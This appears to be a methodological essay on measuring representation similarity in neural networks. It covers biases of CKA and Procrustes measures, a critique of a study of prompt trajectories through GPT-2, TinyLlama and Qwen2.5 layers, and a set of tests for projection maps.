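According to *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024), CKA depends on the square of a direction's variance, while a measure closely related to Procrustes alignment depends on the variance itself. In CKA, a direction with ten times the variance of another therefore counts a hundred times as much when both layers share it.

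The effect is large. In a synthetic test, *Geometric Stability* (2026) removed only the first PCA direction from a representation and compared the result with the original. CKA fell from 1 to 0.273 and a Procrustes score fell to 0.389. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) instead deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. CKA detected a change only after 97% of the directions were gone, when the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the layer had dropped from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Procrustes distance detected a change after about 85% were gone, when accuracy was 70%.

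Language models are especially prone to this fault because a few of their activation vectors are enormous. Suppose the same outlying tokens put 96% of the variance on one direction at two layers, and the remaining variance is unrelated between the layers and spread over 500 directions. CKA is still above 0.999. A high score between middle layers may therefore reflect only the outliers they share.

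In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved that moving part of the data, even a single point, far enough in one direction can make CKA very low. They confirmed this on an image classifier's activations for 10,000 photographs. Moving the activations for one whole class away from the others lowered CKA to almost 0, although the same linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for a single photograph had the same effect, but only when they were moved thousands of units.

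Another of their demonstrations is less convincing. They drew points from two cubes in 1000 dimensions and pulled the cubes apart, which brought CKA below 0.2. They describe the local geometry as unchanged, but this changes which points are nearest neighbours. At the start, two points in the same cube are typically 12.91 apart and two points in different cubes 12.96, so many nearest neighbours must lie in the other cube.

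Davari and colleagues also retrained a network to produce whatever table of CKA scores between its layers they wanted, including one that looks like a Christmas tree. Accuracy hardly changed. For example, it fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they made all the layers look alike. A table of CKA scores therefore doesn't determine what a network can do. However, networks aren't normally trained to produce such a table, and Davari and colleagues say the problematic cases may never arise in many applications. They recommend using several measures.

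CKA is also biased upwards when there are few inputs. For unrelated layers and $n$ inputs, it averages $\sqrt{P_AP_B}/(n-1)$, where $P$ is the participation ratio, roughly the number of directions over which a layer spreads its variance. If both layers have a ratio of 50, the average is 0.34 with 150 inputs and 0.025 with 2000. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased version, which averages 0 for unrelated data and can be slightly negative.

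CKA's weight on large directions is harder to remove because it is partly intentional. Kornblith and colleagues argue that scale carries information, since networks trained from different random starts develop similar large directions. They also proved that any measure that ignores all invertible linear changes, including stretching, gives every comparison the same score once layers have at least as many neurons as there are inputs (and the inputs' vectors are linearly independent). They then trained ten networks of the same design and tested how often each measure matched a layer to its counterpart in another network. CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and measures based on canonical correlation at most 15.1%. So CKA captures something that changes with depth, but a high score needs support from a measure that gives more weight to small differences.

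### A worked case: the paths of 150 prompts

Full-space measures can also replace the map as the main evidence. Pandey and colleagues, whose maps use one projection fitted to layer 0, took all their measurements in the full space of GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5. With $h^{(l)}$ for a prompt's vector at layer $l$ and $v^{(l)} = h^{(l)}-h^{(l-1)}$ for a step, they computed the length of the path and its turning angle at each layer:

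$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert v^{(l)}\rVert,\qquad \kappa^{(l)}=\arccos\frac{v^{(l)}\cdot v^{(l+1)}}{\lVert v^{(l)}\rVert\,\lVert v^{(l+1)}\rVert}$$

The turning angle is 0 for a straight path and about 1.57 radians for a right-angled turn. For categories such as animals, they also computed a convergence index, which is the average distance from members to non-members minus the average distance among members.

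The five groups of 30 prompts had these average turning angles, in radians:

| Prompts | Example | Words in the published examples | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical variations | "a small cat" | 1–4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Category members | "dolphin" | 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Ambiguous words | "The bat flew at night" | 5–6 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Analogies | "hot is to cold as fast is to" | 8 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
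| Multi-step reasoning | "All mammals breathe air. […] Therefore dolphins" | 9–16 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The paper's abstract gives 0.71 to 0.83 radians for reasoning and analogies together, but only the reasoning prompts reach that range. Pandey and colleagues interpret the angle as a sign of how much computation a task requires. The order of the tasks by path length was reasoning, analogies, category members and lexical variations. The convergence index was near zero in early layers and peaked at 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.58 in TinyLlama and 0.53 in Qwen2.5.

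For ambiguous words, they report that the two meanings end up about five times as far apart as they began. But the caption of the corresponding figure attributes its 6.5-fold ratio to "mock data", so the experiment needs to be rerun before anyone relies on this result. The code is public, and the whole extraction takes under four hours on one consumer graphics card.

### What the controls exclude

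Pandey and colleagues ran four controls. In one, they randomly reassigned the category labels, and the peak of the convergence index fell to 0.02 or 0.03. This shows that arbitrary groups of prompts don't give a high index, but the categories could still differ in something other than meaning, such as how many tokens their words need.

In an untrained network, the differences in turning angle between groups shrank to less than 0.05 radians, so the architecture and the prompts alone do not produce them. Shuffling the order of the layers removed the gradual rise in convergence, but shuffling removes any trend with depth, including one caused by growing vectors. The last control repeated the maps with PCA, UMAP and t-SNE, which cannot test numbers that were computed without the maps.

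None of these controls matches the prompts for length. The turning angle rises with the number of words in the examples, except that the two shortest groups are in the opposite order. Length could matter because GPT-2's very large first-token vector has less weight in the average over a long prompt. The untrained-network control cannot test this explanation, because models develop such vectors only through training.

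A made-up example shows that the effect could be large enough. Suppose the first token's vector grows by 23 units per layer in a fixed direction, and the rest of the computation moves the prompt's average by 1 unit per layer, each time in a new direction at right angles to all the others. With five tokens, the first token contributes 23/5 = 4.6 units to each step of the average, and the path turns by 0.30 radians per layer. With 15 tokens, it contributes 1.5 units, and the path turns by 0.79 radians. These angles are close to GPT-2's for lexical variations and reasoning, respectively, because the 23 was chosen to fit them. In real models the first token's vector grows abruptly, not steadily, so the example shows only a possible cause.

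Averaging over tokens should also make a long prompt's path straighter, because steps that differ randomly between tokens partly cancel and leave the steps that the tokens share. On its own, this would give reasoning prompts smaller angles than short ones, but Pandey and colleagues found the opposite.

For single-token prompts, however, they used that token's vector instead of an average. In GPT-2, that token is normally also the first token of the text. This might explain why one-word category members turn more than lexical variations of up to four words, an ordering that length alone does not predict.

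Growth in vector length is a less likely explanation for the angles. Doubling a whole path leaves its angles unchanged, so growth could explain them only if it differed between the groups of prompts. Growth also can't directly inflate the convergence index, because Pandey and colleagues first scaled every vector to length 1. But it does affect path length. If vectors grow with depth, the last few steps can make up most of the path's length, and a number that combines the three models gives most weight to the one with the longest vectors.

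The index has a different fault. It can rise while members of a category move apart. If the average distance among members goes from 0.2 to 0.4 and the distance to non-members from 0.3 to 0.6, the index rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Reporting the two distances separately would show whether animals converge.

To test the claim about reasoning, one could compare each reasoning prompt with the same words in random order, leave out the first token, and subtract the average path of all prompts before measuring angles. *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (2024) found that paths through a medium-sized GPT-2 form a tight bundle around a common average path, so without the subtraction, that common path may account for much of what the measures capture.

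### A test procedure for maps

The following procedure is a synthesis of tests that different researchers have used separately, with some suggested details added.

| Test | Error it detects |
|---|---|
| 1. Project identical copies of one layer as if they were successive layers | Movement from random starts, unfinished optimisation or drift |
| 2. Rotate one layer's activations at random | Movement that depends on how neurons are numbered or axes oriented |
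| 3. Shuffle the correspondence at one layer | Continuity that the alignment method imposes |
| 4. Use an untrained network of the same design | Structure that comes from the inputs or the architecture |
| 5. Repeat over random seeds, values of λ and samples of inputs | Patterns that depend on one arbitrary choice |
| 6. Confirm each claimed movement with a full-space measure | Gaps and movements that exist only on the map |

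Rauber and colleagues used identical copies to expose drift, but the same run also gives a noise level, such as the 95th percentile of the distance points move between two copies. With a fixed seed and a converged layout, the copies may match perfectly, which understates the noise for real layers, since those always differ a little. Adding a small random change to each copy, say 1% of the typical distance between inputs, gives a more realistic level.

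Multiplying a layer's activation vectors by a **random rotation** matrix leaves all distances between them unchanged. A t-SNE or UMAP map, or a per-layer PCA map after Procrustes alignment, should therefore change no more than it did for the copies. A fixed linear projection will usually change a lot. This is legitimate in a residual stream, because the layers share coordinates. In an ordinary classifier, it means the visible movement depends on the arbitrary numbering of the neurons.

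One test is to shuffle the rows of layer 3, so that an alignment penalty pulls each point towards the position of an unrelated input. If the trails stay short anyway, the penalty is overriding the data, so short trails in the real sequence are not evidence of a stable representation.

Shuffling also provides a zero point for the full-space measures. Gröger and colleagues compute a p-value from $K$ shuffles,

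$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}}{K+1}$$

so 199 shuffles with no score as high as the real one give $p=0.005$. For adjacent layers this is a very easy test to pass, because one layer computes its output from the other. A small $p$ shows that the layers are related, not that a particular cluster moved.

**Untrained network.** Clusters on a trained network's map are not necessarily a product of learning, because an untrained network can already group its inputs, as the MNIST classifier did. Davari and colleagues also found high CKA between the early layers of a trained image classifier and those of an untrained one. Comparison with an untrained network does not reveal artefacts that appear only with training, as the first-token problem shows.

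One test is to repeat the projection with different seeds, values of λ and samples of inputs. If a cluster splits at layer 3 with only one seed in ten, the split probably reflects an arbitrary choice by the optimiser. If a split moves to an earlier layer as λ rises, it probably comes from the penalty. New samples of inputs matter most for claims about small neighbourhoods. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) repeated its comparisons on 500 random subsets of photographs. Linear CKA was stable with 10,000 photographs per subset, while a version that emphasises close neighbours varied slightly more than that even with 30,000.

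The choice of full-space measure depends on the claim. If the map shows the 4s separating from the 9s between layers 2 and 3, the analyst can divide the average distance between the two digits by the average distance within each, and check whether the ratio rises between those layers. If a single image seems to change cluster, the analyst can compare its full-space neighbours at both layers, as was done for input C. Testing whether the whole arrangement has changed requires both debiased CKA and neighbour overlap. If only one of them drops, the analyst should report which scale changed.

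Picking the most striking trail and then testing it makes chance movements look significant. With 2000 images, about 100 will move more than the 95% noise level at each step even if nothing has changed. The largest movement on the real maps should therefore be compared with the largest movement among the copies, not with a typical one.
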